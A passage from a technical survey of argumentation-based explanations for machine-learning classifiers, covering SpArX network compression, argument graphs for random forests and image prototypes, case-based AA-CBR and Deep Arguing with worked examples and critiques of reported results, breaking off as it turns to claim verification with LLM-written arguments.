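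Their program computes the gradient of the topic argument's strength with respect to every edge weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the argument reaches the desired strength. Yin and colleagues report that it is effective on synthetic graphs that imitate recommender systems and multilayer perceptrons, including large and dense ones. Because weights stay between 0 and 1 and attacks are separate from supports, the program can make an attack irrelevant but cannot turn it into a support. Under DF-QuAD, if two full-strength attackers both have weights of 1, a small change to either weight has no effect, which is the same problem as before.

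For personal recommendations, new weights can apply to one user alone, but in a shared classifier they would also change the verdicts on other people. Someone who corrects a wrong edge this way should therefore check the new graph on past cases as well as the disputed one.

### Which attacks would fit the strengths

The most drastic change is to redraw the graph. The proofs by Oren and Yun show why finding attacks that fit given base scores and strengths is hard under some semantics and easy under others.

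The weighted h-categorizer divides an argument's base score β by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' strengths. The argument therefore has strength s only if its attackers' strengths sum to β/s − 1. The task is then to choose arguments whose strengths add up to exactly this number, which is the subset-sum problem and is NP-complete.

To prove that the task is just as hard, Oren and Yun turn any subset-sum problem into an argument graph. In their example, the question is which of the numbers 23, 94, 1, 37 and 40 add up to 100. Each number becomes an argument with a small strength proportional to the number, from 0.0004 for 1 to 0.0386 for 94. Each of these arguments has a base score equal to its strength, so nothing can attack it. A sixth argument has base score 1 and a desired strength of 0.9606, so its attackers' strengths must add up to 0.041, as those of the arguments for 23, 37 and 40 do.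 A fast method for finding attacks would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

The semantics that gives priority to the number of attackers leads to a similar problem, except that the size of the subset is also fixed. Under the semantics that uses only the strongest attacker, one needs only an argument whose strength is β/s − 1, which a lookup table finds immediately. As printed, Oren and Yun's test looks for an attacker even when an argument's strength equals its base score, so it usually rejects graphs with unattacked arguments. Skipping such arguments fixes this without slowing the test.

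Oren and Yun report that their program can rarely handle more than about 13 arguments in reasonable time. This limit is probably due more to the program than to the problem. One can choose each argument's attackers separately, and 13 arguments have only 8,192 subsets, so trying them all would be quick. But the number doubles with each additional argument, so this approach also eventually becomes too slow.

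The MLP-based semantics leads to the same subset-sum problem if every attack has weight −1. If the weights are unrestricted, the problem is trivial, because a single edge from any argument with non-zero strength can supply the required aggregate. Learning a classifier is similar in that backpropagation can adjust the weights, but choosing the edges requires a search.

### Evidence from readers

The papers on contributions and changes evaluate their methods with proofs, worked examples, synthetic graphs and a network with a planted bias. These evaluations show what the methods compute, but a correct explanation can still confuse readers. *Contrastive Explanations* proposes future user studies to test whether contrasts help people understand how argument graphs work.

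*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) did involve human participants. It used two dialogues and analysed both the graphs the researchers had intended and graphs that came from the participants. It concludes that models of argument need support edges and probabilities. However, it studies how people interpret a dialogue, which is a different task from predicting or correcting a learnt classifier's output.

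The example with two attackers would make a simple test of that skill. Participants would see the graph and predict the claim's strength after one attacker is removed. Under DF-QuAD its strength stays at 0, while under the MLP-based semantics it rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The graph is the same in both cases, so participants can answer correctly only if they also understand the formula.

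## Shrinking a trained neural network to a readable argument graph

The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm look for a small graph from the start. One can also begin with a large network that already works. Any multilayer perceptron with logistic units is already an argument graph, so translating it is easy, but the resulting graph is as big as the network. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) therefore shrinks the network before translating it.

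### Merging neurons that behave alike

SpArX works in four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the data and record the output of every hidden neuron for every case.
2. In each hidden layer, group the neurons whose recorded outputs are similar. The user chooses the compression level, so 80% reduces 100 neurons to 20 groups.
3. Replace each group with one neuron. Its bias and its incoming weights are the averages of its members' values, and its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs.
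4. Translate the smaller network into arguments, attacks and supports.

The inputs and the classes stay as they are. Outgoing weights must be summed because one neuron now replaces several. If two neurons always have the same output and support a class with weights 3 and 1, a single neuron with that output and a weight of 4 has exactly the same effect. Merging neurons whose outputs are only similar introduces errors.

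Suppose *income* and *savings* feed two hidden neurons, both with bias −2. The weights from *income* are 4 and 3, and those from *savings* are 1 and 2. The hidden neurons support *loan* with weights 3 and 1, and *loan* has bias −2. Merging the two hidden neurons gives one neuron with bias −2, incoming weights of 3.5 and 1.5, and an outgoing weight of 4.

| Applicant has | First neuron | Second neuron | Merged neuron | *Loan* before | *Loan* after |
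|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Income only | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Savings only | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The largest error is 0.05 and no verdict changes. But the grouping depends only on the neurons' outputs, not on their outgoing weights. Suppose the first neuron supports *loan* with weight 3, the second attacks it with weight −3, and *loan* has bias 0. The original network gives *loan* a strength of 0.61 for an applicant with income only and 0.33 for one with savings only. After the merge, the outgoing weights sum to 0, so *loan* has a strength of 0.5 for every applicant.

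Some neurons can't be merged without destroying the function the network computes. In the first staircase graph, merging *upstairs only* and *downstairs only* averages incoming weights of 10 and −10 to 0, so the light stays off whatever the switch positions.

### One graph for all inputs or one graph per input

The procedure above gives a global graph, which is meant to describe the network's behaviour on all inputs. SpArX can also produce a local graph, which explains the output for one input. To do this, it gives more weight to cases that resemble that input when it groups the neurons and computes the edges. It also multiplies each neuron's outgoing weight by the ratio of that neuron's output to the merged neuron's output.

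If only the explained case counts, this correction makes the merge exact for that case. In the example with weights of 3 and −3, the merged neuron's edge to *loan* gets a weight of −1.84 for the applicant with savings only, which restores the strength of 0.33. For the applicant with income only, the weight is 0.55. The same hidden argument therefore attacks *loan* for the first applicant and supports it for the second, so a reader who generalises from either graph will be wrong about the other applicant.

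### Measuring what the merge loses

*SpArX* measures two kinds of error. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the network's outputs and the small graph's outputs. Structural unfaithfulness also compares each hidden neuron with the argument that replaced it. Local versions of both measures give more weight to nearby cases.

In the two loan examples, input-output unfaithfulness is 0.0025 when both neurons support *loan* and 0.040 when one attacks it. The hidden neurons have the same outputs in both examples, so they contribute 0.038 to structural unfaithfulness in each. A low structural error in the hidden layers therefore does not guarantee that the graph gives the same decisions as the network.

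The experiments use data sets such as Iris, breast cancer diagnoses and COMPAS. They compare SpArX's global explanations with those of HAP, a pruning method that deletes the parts of a network that matter least to its error. They compare its local explanations with those of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one case. *SpArX* reports more faithful explanations than either method gave. Some of the advantage over LIME comes from the greater detail of SpArX's graphs. A SpArX graph has an edge from every feature to every hidden argument in the first layer, whereas LIME gives one number per feature and does not cover hidden layers.

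Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, tried to reduce the error by merging one layer at a time. SpArX groups the neurons of every layer by their outputs in the original network. Kim and Lee recompute the outputs after each merge, so the grouping of the next layer takes the earlier errors into account. They tested this on 569 breast cancer cases with 30 features, at 80% compression. The table shows global input-output unfaithfulness for networks with 100 neurons per layer, with the approximate number of edges that remain:

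| Hidden layers | SpArX | Layer by layer | Edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 4,200 |
| 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 8,200 |

The new method is never worse in these global tests, but the gains are mostly small and almost vanish with 500 neurons per layer. The change from 0.0131 to 0.0104 is a reduction of 21%, though Kim and Lee call it a 26% improvement. Both methods have their smallest errors in this table on the deepest networks, even though Kim and Lee were motivated by errors building up from layer to layer.

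The last column shows the bigger problem. Compressing the neurons by 80% removes about 95% of the edges, but a graph with 2,200 edges is still unreadable. Kim and Lee measure "cognitive complexity" by multiplying the numbers of arguments in the hidden layers, which gives the number of routes through them. Five layers of 20 arguments have 3.2 million routes, compared with two in the mushroom graph described earlier. To get near that size, SpArX would have to start from a shallow network or merge neurons far more aggressively, and accept the resulting errors.

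### Which explanations survive compression

A graph can reproduce the network's outputs and still give different reasons for them. *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four data sets. The team, which included two of the inventors of SpArX, scored the influence of each argument and each edge on a class before and after compression. Where SpArX had merged several neurons, they averaged the original scores.

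The arguments' gradient-based scores kept a rank correlation above 0.8 with the original scores, even at 90% compression. At 60% compression, about two-thirds of the ten most influential arguments were still in the top ten.

When edges were ranked by their Shapley values, only 25% to 31% of the top ten stayed in the top ten at 20% compression. On three of the four data sets, this share was clearly higher at 80% compression, probably because a smaller graph has fewer edges to rank.

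This matters because many other methods can rank input features, and a graph adds the edges. The claim that it shows the network's reasoning depends on which arguments attack or support which others. The evidence is preliminary, though. Peacock and colleagues tested edges on much smaller networks than they used to test arguments, with at most ten neurons per hidden layer, and used a different kind of score. They also note that both scores ignore the edge weights, and without its weights the graph no longer computes the same function as the network.

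They also tried to transfer corrections from the small graph to the network, using Yin and colleagues' method for finding edge weights that give a desired strength. They divided each new weight equally among the edges that SpArX had merged. This produced the desired strength in the original network in only 2% to 21% of cases, though it usually moved the strength in the right direction. Starting a full search from these weights cut the running time by 43% to 87% at 90% compression, on networks with at least 500 edges. So the small graph can speed up a correction, but an edit that works there may not work in the network.

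### Hidden arguments without names

In the loan example, people can understand *income* and *savings*, but the merged neuron has no name. It has a base score, two supporters and an edge to *loan*, but nobody has stated the reason it is supposed to represent. Reducing 100 such neurons to 20 leaves fewer unnamed arguments, but each one may combine several functions. This may make them harder to name, because neurons with similar outputs on the available data can respond to different features.

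Kim and Lee raise a related concern that calling a base score a prior belief is misleading, because in a network the score comes from a bias that training adjusted from an arbitrary starting point.

The SpArX paper gives two replies. The first is that arguments in these graphs are abstract, and that "they are in dialectical relationships with each other" is what makes them arguments. This follows Dung, who also defined an argument by its relations alone. But Dung abstracted from arguments that people had made. Readers of the graph about the quarrel between A and B can go back to what the two said, which they can't do for a hidden neuron.

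The other reply is a practical aid in *SpArX*, which draws a word cloud of the input features that most affect a hidden argument. If *income* and *savings* dominate the cloud, a reader might call the argument "financial security". This works best in the first hidden layer, since the arguments in later layers depend on other unnamed arguments.

Even in the first layer, a word cloud can leave out important information, such as an argument's base score. In the second staircase graph, *at least one* and *both* have identical incoming edges, so they would have identical word clouds, yet one supports *light* and the other attacks it. They activate differently only because of their base scores, which determine how many switches each needs.

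*SpArX* does not test whether such displays help people, leaving human studies to future work. The earlier *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020), which shares one author (Toni) with *SpArX*, also built explanations from the inner layers of networks. It reports experiments in which people found the explanations comprehensible and in line with their own judgement. This is somewhat encouraging, but the result depends on how the explanations were presented, so it does not carry over to *SpArX*'s graphs.

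*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) avoids unnamed arguments by building the graph from statistical relationships in the data instead of from the network. Every argument is a named feature value, but a graph built this way may not match what the model does.

A random forest can be translated exactly into an argument graph in which every argument in the middle layer has a readable meaning. The forest is a collection of decision trees that decide by majority vote, and every path through a tree is a rule about the features. In *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) turn each rule into an argument in the middle layer. Feature values that contradict a rule attack it, and the rule supports its own class and attacks the others. The arguments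 are accepted or rejected outright instead of having gradual strengths, and the accepted class is the one the forest chooses, unless the vote is tied. The graph has as many rules as the forest, so it may still be too large to read.

### Pictures as arguments

For images, even the inputs lack useful names, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) uses prototypes instead of pixels. Each of the 1,024 prototypes is a pattern tied to a small patch of a training image, such as a bird's beak. A standard image network divides a new image into a 7-by-7 grid, and the classifier records where each prototype fits best, allowing at most one prototype per square. These matches are the input arguments. They feed a hidden layer of 400 units, which SpArX then merges. Each unit outputs a grid instead of a single number, so readers can see which part of the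 image it responds to.

In one example, the researchers coloured the tail of a Baird's sparrow black. The beak and eye supported the correct species through one hidden argument, and the tail attacked that species through another, so the graph could express both "this looks like that" and "this differs from that".

ProtoArgNet was more accurate than eight other prototype-based classifiers:

| Data set | ProtoArgNet (%) | Best of the others (%) | ProtoArgNet with 24 hidden units (%) |
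|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 85.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| Car models | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Brain tumour scans | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| Artificial shapes | 99.8 | 50.6 | 99.8 |

In the last task, the label depends on whether a triangle and a circle are at opposite ends of the same row. The other classifiers detect which prototypes are present but not their relative positions, so they do no better than guessing.

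The last column shows high accuracy with 94% of the hidden units removed, but the graphs are local, and the method recomputes them for every image. As the loan example showed, a local merge is designed to be right about its own case, so this accuracy is no evidence that one graph with 24 hidden arguments could replace the classifier.

Ayoobi and colleagues measure an explanation's complexity by its number of active prototypes. On average, ProtoArgNet uses 24.6 per bird and 8.4 per car, compared with 95 and 71 for the next lowest method. This count leaves out the hidden arguments. With 24 hidden arguments, the average bird explanation still has about 590 edges from prototypes into the hidden layer. The researchers also acknowledge that some prototypes may mean nothing to people, even though they are pictures.

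*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents the explanation as a debate between two agents. One argues for the class that the classifier chose and the other for its second choice. They take turns putting forward visual features. Each agent treats the other's features as supports if they raise its own confidence in the chosen class, and as attacks if they lower it. The agents can therefore disagree about whether a feature supports or attacks the chosen class.

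A separate model, trained to imitate the classifier, supplies the features. With DenseNet-121, a common image network, this model's prediction after the debate matched the classifier's on 99% of animal images and 96% of human faces. The best of four standard methods, which included LIME, reached 70% and 74%. The two agents agreed by the end of the debate on only 24% of the animal images and 42% of the faces.

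Kori and colleagues also measure "correctness", but as agreement with the true labels instead of with the classifier, so an unfaithful imitation can score well. When they trained a face classifier on partly wrong labels, it was right on 61% of the test images and its imitation on 91%. If both figures refer to the same labels, the two models disagreed on at least 30% of the images before any debate began. The features appear as highlighted regions without names, and the researchers suggest that experts in each field could help give them meanings.

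## Classifying by past cases that attack and support one another

Case-based argumentation avoids unnamed hidden arguments by using past cases as arguments. Each node is a labelled example, such as a court decision or a photograph, and is an argument for giving a new case the same label. A reader can look up every argument in the graph, but not always the reason one case attacks another.

### Precedents and exceptions

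The original method is called AA-CBR, for "abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning". Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016), in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, illustrate it with Bob, who wants to rent out a room for £800 to £900 a month. The default assumption is that this price is reasonable. Bob knows about three other rooms:

- A small room went for a price outside this range.
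- A small room with an en-suite bathroom went for a price in the range.
- A small room in an open-plan flat went for a price in the range.

One case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and all of the other's features plus at least one more. There is no attack if a third case with the attacker's outcome has a feature set between theirs, since that case already makes the attack. The default is an argument without features. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes those cases from consideration. Dung's cautious rules then determine whether the default is accepted.

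Bob's room is small and en-suite, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym, so all three past cases are relevant. The small room attacks the default, but the other two attack the small room, so the default is accepted. If a fourth room that was small, en-suite and open-plan had a price outside the range, it would attack both cases that defend the default, and the default would be rejected. The chain of attacks serves as the explanation for the classification.

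Čyras and colleagues call a past case "nearest" if the new case has all of that case's features and no larger past case also fits. They prove that a single nearest case always determines the outcome. The fourth room is the only nearest case in this example, so the label follows without the debate. The debate can change the label only when several nearest cases disagree.

Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025), in *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, give an example where they do. A new patient eats five fruits a day, exceeds the recommended calories, drinks enough water and often eats fatty food. By default, a diet is unhealthy. Four earlier patients had these features:

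| Patient | Features | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fruit | healthy |
| 2 | fruit, excess calories | unhealthy |
| 3 | fruit, excess calories, water | healthy |
| 4 | fruit, excess calories, fatty food | unhealthy |

AA-CBR predicts a healthy diet. Patient 3 defeats patient 2, so patient 1 defeats the default. Patient 4 has no effect, because patient 2 lies between patients 4 and 1. Gould and colleagues therefore let cases with the same outcome support each other. Patient 4 then supports patient 2, which counts as an attack on patient 1, and the prediction changes to unhealthy. They consider this prediction better because the past cases contain more evidence for it, but the four patients are evenly split between the two outcomes, and only the default breaks the tie.

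Contradictory records cause a different problem. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) illustrates it with a court that presumes innocence. If one defendant was convicted of homicide and another was acquitted on the same recorded facts, the two cases attack each other and neither is accepted. The default is not accepted either, because no accepted case defends it against the conviction. The next defendant is therefore classified as guilty only because the records conflict. Paulino-Passos and Toni define a variant that avoids this.

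AA-CBR also treats all features as equally important. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024) lets users rank the features, but they have to know the right ranking in advance.

### Learning how much each case counts

*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025) presents Gradual AA-CBR, which learns the importance of features and cases from data. The method gives every case a base score and every edge a weight. Cases attack cases with other labels and support cases with the same label. Each class has a target argument in place of the single default, and the new case gets the label of the strongest target.

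All the numbers in the graph come from a weighted sum of each case's features. Of any two cases, the one with the higher sum counts as more exceptional and points to the other. Gradient descent adjusts the feature weights, which changes the graph. Unlike the genetic algorithm described earlier, gradient descent doesn't need to search over possible sets of edges, because an edge can weaken gradually until it disappears.

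Gradual AA-CBR reached 98% accuracy on Mushroom, compared with 48% for AA-CBR and 99% for a neural network. On Iris it matched the network at 97%. These networks had no hidden layer, so the comparison is essentially with logistic regression. The figures are the best Gould and Toni observed. Training worked from 79% of the random starting points on Iris, but from only 16% on breast cancer data and 11% on Glioma, a set of brain tumour records. Training typically started with the model giving every case the same label, and it could get stuck there.

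The single weighted sum also limits the classifier. A new case affects the graph only through its own sum, so the classifier can only divide the range of sums into intervals and label each one. A reader would learn more from the list of feature weights than from a graph of 200 mushroom training cases.

### How Deep Arguing builds its graph

Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, replace the weighted sum with neural networks and use far fewer cases. The method works as follows:

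1. Divide the training examples of each class into clusters, using the standard k-means algorithm, and keep the example nearest the centre of each cluster. These examples form the casebase. All the experiments use five per class.
2. Let a network assign every case a base score from 0 to 1.
3. Let another network describe every case by 64 or 128 learnt features, and use these to compute which cases are more exceptional than others.
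4. Draw attacks and supports from more exceptional cases to less exceptional ones, and weaken the redundant edges.
5. Add one target argument per class. All targets have the features of the average case, so they start with the same base score.
6. Add the new case, which attacks the cases that are irrelevant to it.
7. Update the strengths a fixed number of times and choose the class with the strongest target.

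The degree to which case i is more exceptional than case j is

e(i, j) = max(0, average of [2φ(α(fᵢ − fⱼ)) − 1]),

where φ is the logistic function, fᵢ and fⱼ are the two cases' values for a feature, and the average runs over all features. The constant α is large, between 10 and 1,000 in the experiments. The term in square brackets is therefore close to 1 if i has the clearly higher value and close to −1 if j does. Roughly, e(i, j) is the share of features on which i is higher minus the share on which it is lower, with negative results set to 0. At most one of two cases can therefore point to the other.

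Step 4 applies the minimality condition, a gradual version of the rule that nothing may lie between attacker and target. For each other case k, the program computes 1 − min(e(i, k), e(k, j)), which is close to 0 if k clearly lies between i and j. The size of the edge's weight is the smallest of these values and e(i, j). For an attack, k ranges over the cases with the attacker's label, while for a support it ranges over all cases, so supports are easier to weaken than attacks. In practice, a smooth approximation replaces the minimum over all k so that training can adjust several cases at once.

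The new case N attacks case j with weight −(1 − e(N, j)), so the attack is negligible only when N clearly exceeds j. Gould and Toni print this formula without the minus sign, which would turn the attacks into supports, but they also state that the weights lie between −1 and 0.

### A worked example with four rooms

Bob's four past rooms can show the calculation. Suppose the network has learnt two features, α is large, and all base scores are 1.

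| Argument | Label | Learnt features |
|---|---|---|
| Small | outside the range | 1, 1 |
| En-suite | in the range | 3, 2 |
| Open-plan | in the range | 2, 3 |
| Both | outside the range | 4, 4 |
| The two targets | one for each label | 0, 0 |

*Both* exceeds every other room on both features. *En-suite* and *open-plan* each exceed the other on one feature, so there is no edge between them. After the minimality condition, eight edges remain, all with a weight of 1 or −1:

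- *Both* attacks *en-suite* and *open-plan*.
- *En-suite* and *open-plan* each attack *small* and the target *outside*.
- *Small* attacks the target *in range* and supports the target *outside*.

*Both* has no edge to the target *in range*, because *small* has the same label and lies between them.

Strengths follow the crude rule from the loan example, with the cut-off at 0 but not the one at 1. The table shows the strengths for three new rooms:

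| Argument | En-suite, open-plan and gym (features 5, 5) | En-suite and gym (3.5, 2.5) | Identical to *both* (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| En-suite | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open-plan | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target *in range* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target *outside* | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first room exceeds all four past rooms and attacks none of them, so the result is the same as under AA-CBR. The second room attacks *open-plan* and *both*. *En-suite* can then defeat *small*, so the price is in the range.

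The third room reveals a flaw in the classifier, which predicts a price inside the range although an identical past room went for a price outside it. No case exceeds itself, so e(N, j) is 0 when N and j are identical, and N attacks j with full weight. The two also have the same base score, so without supporters j always drops to 0, whatever the networks have learnt. AA-CBR avoids this because a new case attacks only past cases with a feature that it lacks. The effect may be useful during training, since it stops a case from influencing the prediction of its own label. In use, it removes the precedent that a reader would expect to see in the explanation, though other cases may still produce the right label.

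### Strengths above 1

In the first column, the target *outside* has a strength of 2. Gould and Toni define strengths as numbers from 0 to 1, but their rule uses a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and they state no upper limit on the result. They call the rule the MLP-based semantics, but it uses neither log-odds nor the logistic curve.

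This doesn't affect the choice of label, which depends only on which target is strongest. A cap at 1 could harm training, because a softmax of capped strengths limits the classifier's confidence, as with the three iris species. With ten classes, the limit would be about 23%. Without a cap, confidence can approach 100%, but readers can no longer interpret a strength as a degree of acceptance. An argument with strength 2 also attacks twice as strongly as a fully accepted one, so they can't judge an attack from its edge weight alone.

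### What the training rewards

Training reduces the classification error plus several penalties on the graph. One penalty keeps every case more exceptional than the targets, so that attacks and supports lead towards the targets. The others discourage cycles and unnecessary edges.

The penalty for cycles is

trace(e^M) − n,

where n is the number of cases and M is a table of the squared edge weights between them. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the matrix exponential e^M is the sum I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of M³, for example, add up the products of squared weights along all routes of three edges that end where they began. The identity matrix contributes n, which the formula subtracts, so the penalty is 0 exactly when the graph has no cycles. It is also smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it step by step.

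The penalty is necessary because the comparison of cases rules out two-way edges but not longer cycles. Suppose three cases have features (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). The first exceeds the second on two of the three features, the second exceeds the third on two, and the third exceeds the first on two. The three cases therefore form a cycle, in which each edge can have a weight of 1/3. Gould and Toni call the relation a "soft partial order", but a partial order cannot contain such a cycle.

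For this ring, the penalty is about 0.0007. On six of the nine data sets, training multiplies the penalty by 0.0001, so it has practically no effect on the total error. The ring also does little harm, because a change shrinks to 1/27 of its original size after one trip around it. Many overlapping cycles could still keep the strengths from settling, but the penalty for them is also much larger.

The sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the edge weights and divides by n. Shrinking any weight by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount, whatever its size, so training tends to push the weights of useless edges all the way to 0. Gould and Toni set this penalty to zero for the two MNIST data sets, so nothing in that training favours a sparse graph.

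### Why the updates stop

Since the penalty doesn't guarantee an acyclic graph, the strengths may never converge. Gould and Toni therefore stop after a fixed number of updates, from 5 on Glioma to 90 on Chess. This also helps training, because the effect of an early argument shrinks with every edge it passes through. Over ten edges of weight 0.5, it falls to about 0.001, which leaves a very small gradient for training.

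The number of updates chosen for each dataset does not match the size of its graph. Adult has ten cases, so an acyclic graph would settle in at most 11 updates, but the experiments use 65. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50 cases. A chain from the new image to a target could have up to 51 edges, but the experiments use ten updates, so the new image cannot affect the target through a chain longer than ten edges.

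The description of the program also differs from the formal definition, which treats the new case as an ordinary attacker in every update. In the description, the new case's attacks apply only once, at the start, and later updates use the original base scores and the edges between past cases. If the program worked exactly this way, the new case would stop affecting the scores in an acyclic graph after enough updates, and every input would get the same label. The accuracy of the classifiers suggests that the program keeps the attacks in some form.

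### Accuracy against other classifiers

The table shows average F1 scores over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The F1 score for a class combines the share of cases in that class that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right. Gould and Toni average this score over the classes.

| Data set | Deep Arguing | Plain network | Decision tree | Gradual AA-CBR |
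|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.78 (0.75) | 79.01 (0.45) | 78.06 (0.02) | failed |
| Bank | 76.81 (0.40) | 77.36 (0.44) | 72.27 (0.07) | failed |
| Chess | 75.93 (2.06) | 82.42 (1.33) | 56.54 (0.47) | failed |
| Covertype | 67.05 (0.24) | 67.28 (0.55) | 54.16 (190.16) | failed |
| Glioma | 82.33 (1.91) | 81.39 (1.76) | 82.02 (0.45) | 34.10 (1.06) |
| Higgs | 76.65 (0.17) | 77.89 (0.03) | 70.37 (0.00) | failed |
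| CIFAR-10 | 83.95 (0.21) | 82.69 (0.41) | – | – |
| MNIST | 96.30 (1.22) | 93.52 (4.80) | – | – |
| Fashion MNIST | 84.83 (1.04) | 81.41 (5.35) | – | – |

The deviation of 190.16 for the Covertype tree must be a misprint, since five scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation much above 55.

On tabular data, Deep Arguing usually scores within about one point of the plain network, except on Chess, where it scores 6.5 points lower. Chess has 18 classes, the most of any of the data sets. Gould and Toni write that their method considerably outperforms decision trees. This is true on four of the six data sets, but on Adult and Glioma the difference is less than one point. A reader has to follow at most ten answers to trace a tree's decision, because tree depth was capped at ten.

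Deep Arguing is more accurate than the plain network on all three image sets, but the plain network is a weak baseline. Networks of this kind usually reach about 99% accuracy on MNIST and over 90% on CIFAR-10. The plain networks were trained with the settings chosen for Deep Arguing, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The large deviations on the two MNIST sets also suggest that some runs trained poorly. The results support the claim that adding the graph does little harm to accuracy, but they are poor evidence that it improves accuracy.

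The table in *Deep Arguing* lists the failures of the older method, Gradual AA-CBR, as timeouts, but according to the appendix the program ran out of memory. Gradual AA-CBR treats every training case as an argument and stores a number for every pair of them. The Higgs dataset has 11 million records, so it would require more than 10 trillion numbers.

On Glioma, the older method scored 34.10, although its own paper reported an F1 score of 86. The two results are compatible because the earlier figure was the best result observed, and training worked from only 11% of starting points. At that rate, the chance that five runs all fail is about 56%. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always chooses the same one scores 33.3, so 34.10 is about what one would expect if all five runs failed.

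### How much of the reasoning a reader can follow

Gould and Toni describe the graph as a faithful explanation, which is true of the full graph because its edges produce the label. But the full graph for one CIFAR-10 image has 61 arguments and up to 1,785 edges, and they concede that it is complex. The explanation they discuss is a small part of this graph, with only the ships, the trucks, their two targets and the new image, and without any edges weaker than 0.25.

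In this smaller graph, the new image attacks four of the five trucks but only one ship, which was photographed from above. No truck attacks a ship. The ship target ends up stronger, so the classifier labels the image a ship. This reasoning is easy to follow and also explains why the label is not "truck".

However, the filtering again raises doubt about faithfulness. The graph omits 40 of the 50 past images, although each may attack the ship or truck target. The effects of weak edges can also add up, since five attacks of weight 0.2 have the same effect as one of weight 1 if the attackers are equally strong. One could test faithfulness by computing the strengths in the filtered graph and checking how often it gives the same label as the full graph. Gould and Toni do not report such a test.

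A more basic difficulty is that the numbers in the graph are unexplained. In Bob's example, one room is an exception to another because it has an extra feature, such as an en-suite bathroom. In *Deep Arguing*, one photograph is an exception to another because it has higher values on most of 64 learnt features, and nobody knows what these features measure. A reader can see that a ship attacks a truck, but not why a ship should be an exception to a truck. The new image's attacks, which account for much of the result here, come from the same unexplained comparison. The network that assigns base scores gives every displayed case a 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

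The photographs may also encourage readers to invent reasons. The camera angle could plausibly explain why one ship is irrelevant, but the network may have responded to the colour of the water. *Deep Arguing* includes no user study, so it is unknown whether its graphs help people predict the classifier's decisions or notice its mistakes.

### Cases with named features

Other methods name the features, so people can understand the edges as well as the nodes. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) first train a network to list the objects in an image with attributes such as size, shape and material. AA-CBR then compares these lists, so a case may attack another because it also contains a large cube. This method requires someone to label the objects in the training images.

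They tested the method on artificial scenes with a misleading colour cue. Images of one class always contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. The case-based classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 75.6% on images with the cue to 75.1% on images without it. The best competing method, which is network-based and also works with objects, fell from 98.9% to 82.4%. The case-based classifier was therefore less sensitive to the cue but still less accurate. On a harder version with six classes, it reached 63%, compared with 91% for the competing method. Its largest graph used more than 900 representative cases, far too many to read as a whole.

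Peters and colleagues compare cases by features with a known direction. For example, more casualties count in favour of classifying an incident as terrorism. A past case determines the label of a new one if the new case supports that label at least as strongly on every feature. If the new case is weaker on some features, the program checks whether its stronger features are important enough to compensate. The importance scores come from a separate model made of many decision trees, so the method again relies partly on an opaque model. If the past cases justify neither label, or both, the classifier chooses the more common label. Peters and colleagues consider it informative to know when precedent justifies neither label. Deep Arguing does not identify such cases, because it always chooses the strongest target, however small the lead.

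## Judging claims with argument graphs written by language models

The classifiers discussed so far take their arguments from features, neurons or past cases. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can write the arguments itself. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced systems of this kind. Their task is claim verification, which means classifying a sentence such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" as true or false. The system works in three steps:

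1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, which gives a graph of depth 1. At depth 2, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these two arguments.
2. In separate prompts, the model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%. These ratings become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system classifies the claim as true if its strength is above 0.5.

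The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence that it is true.

### Contesting a verdict

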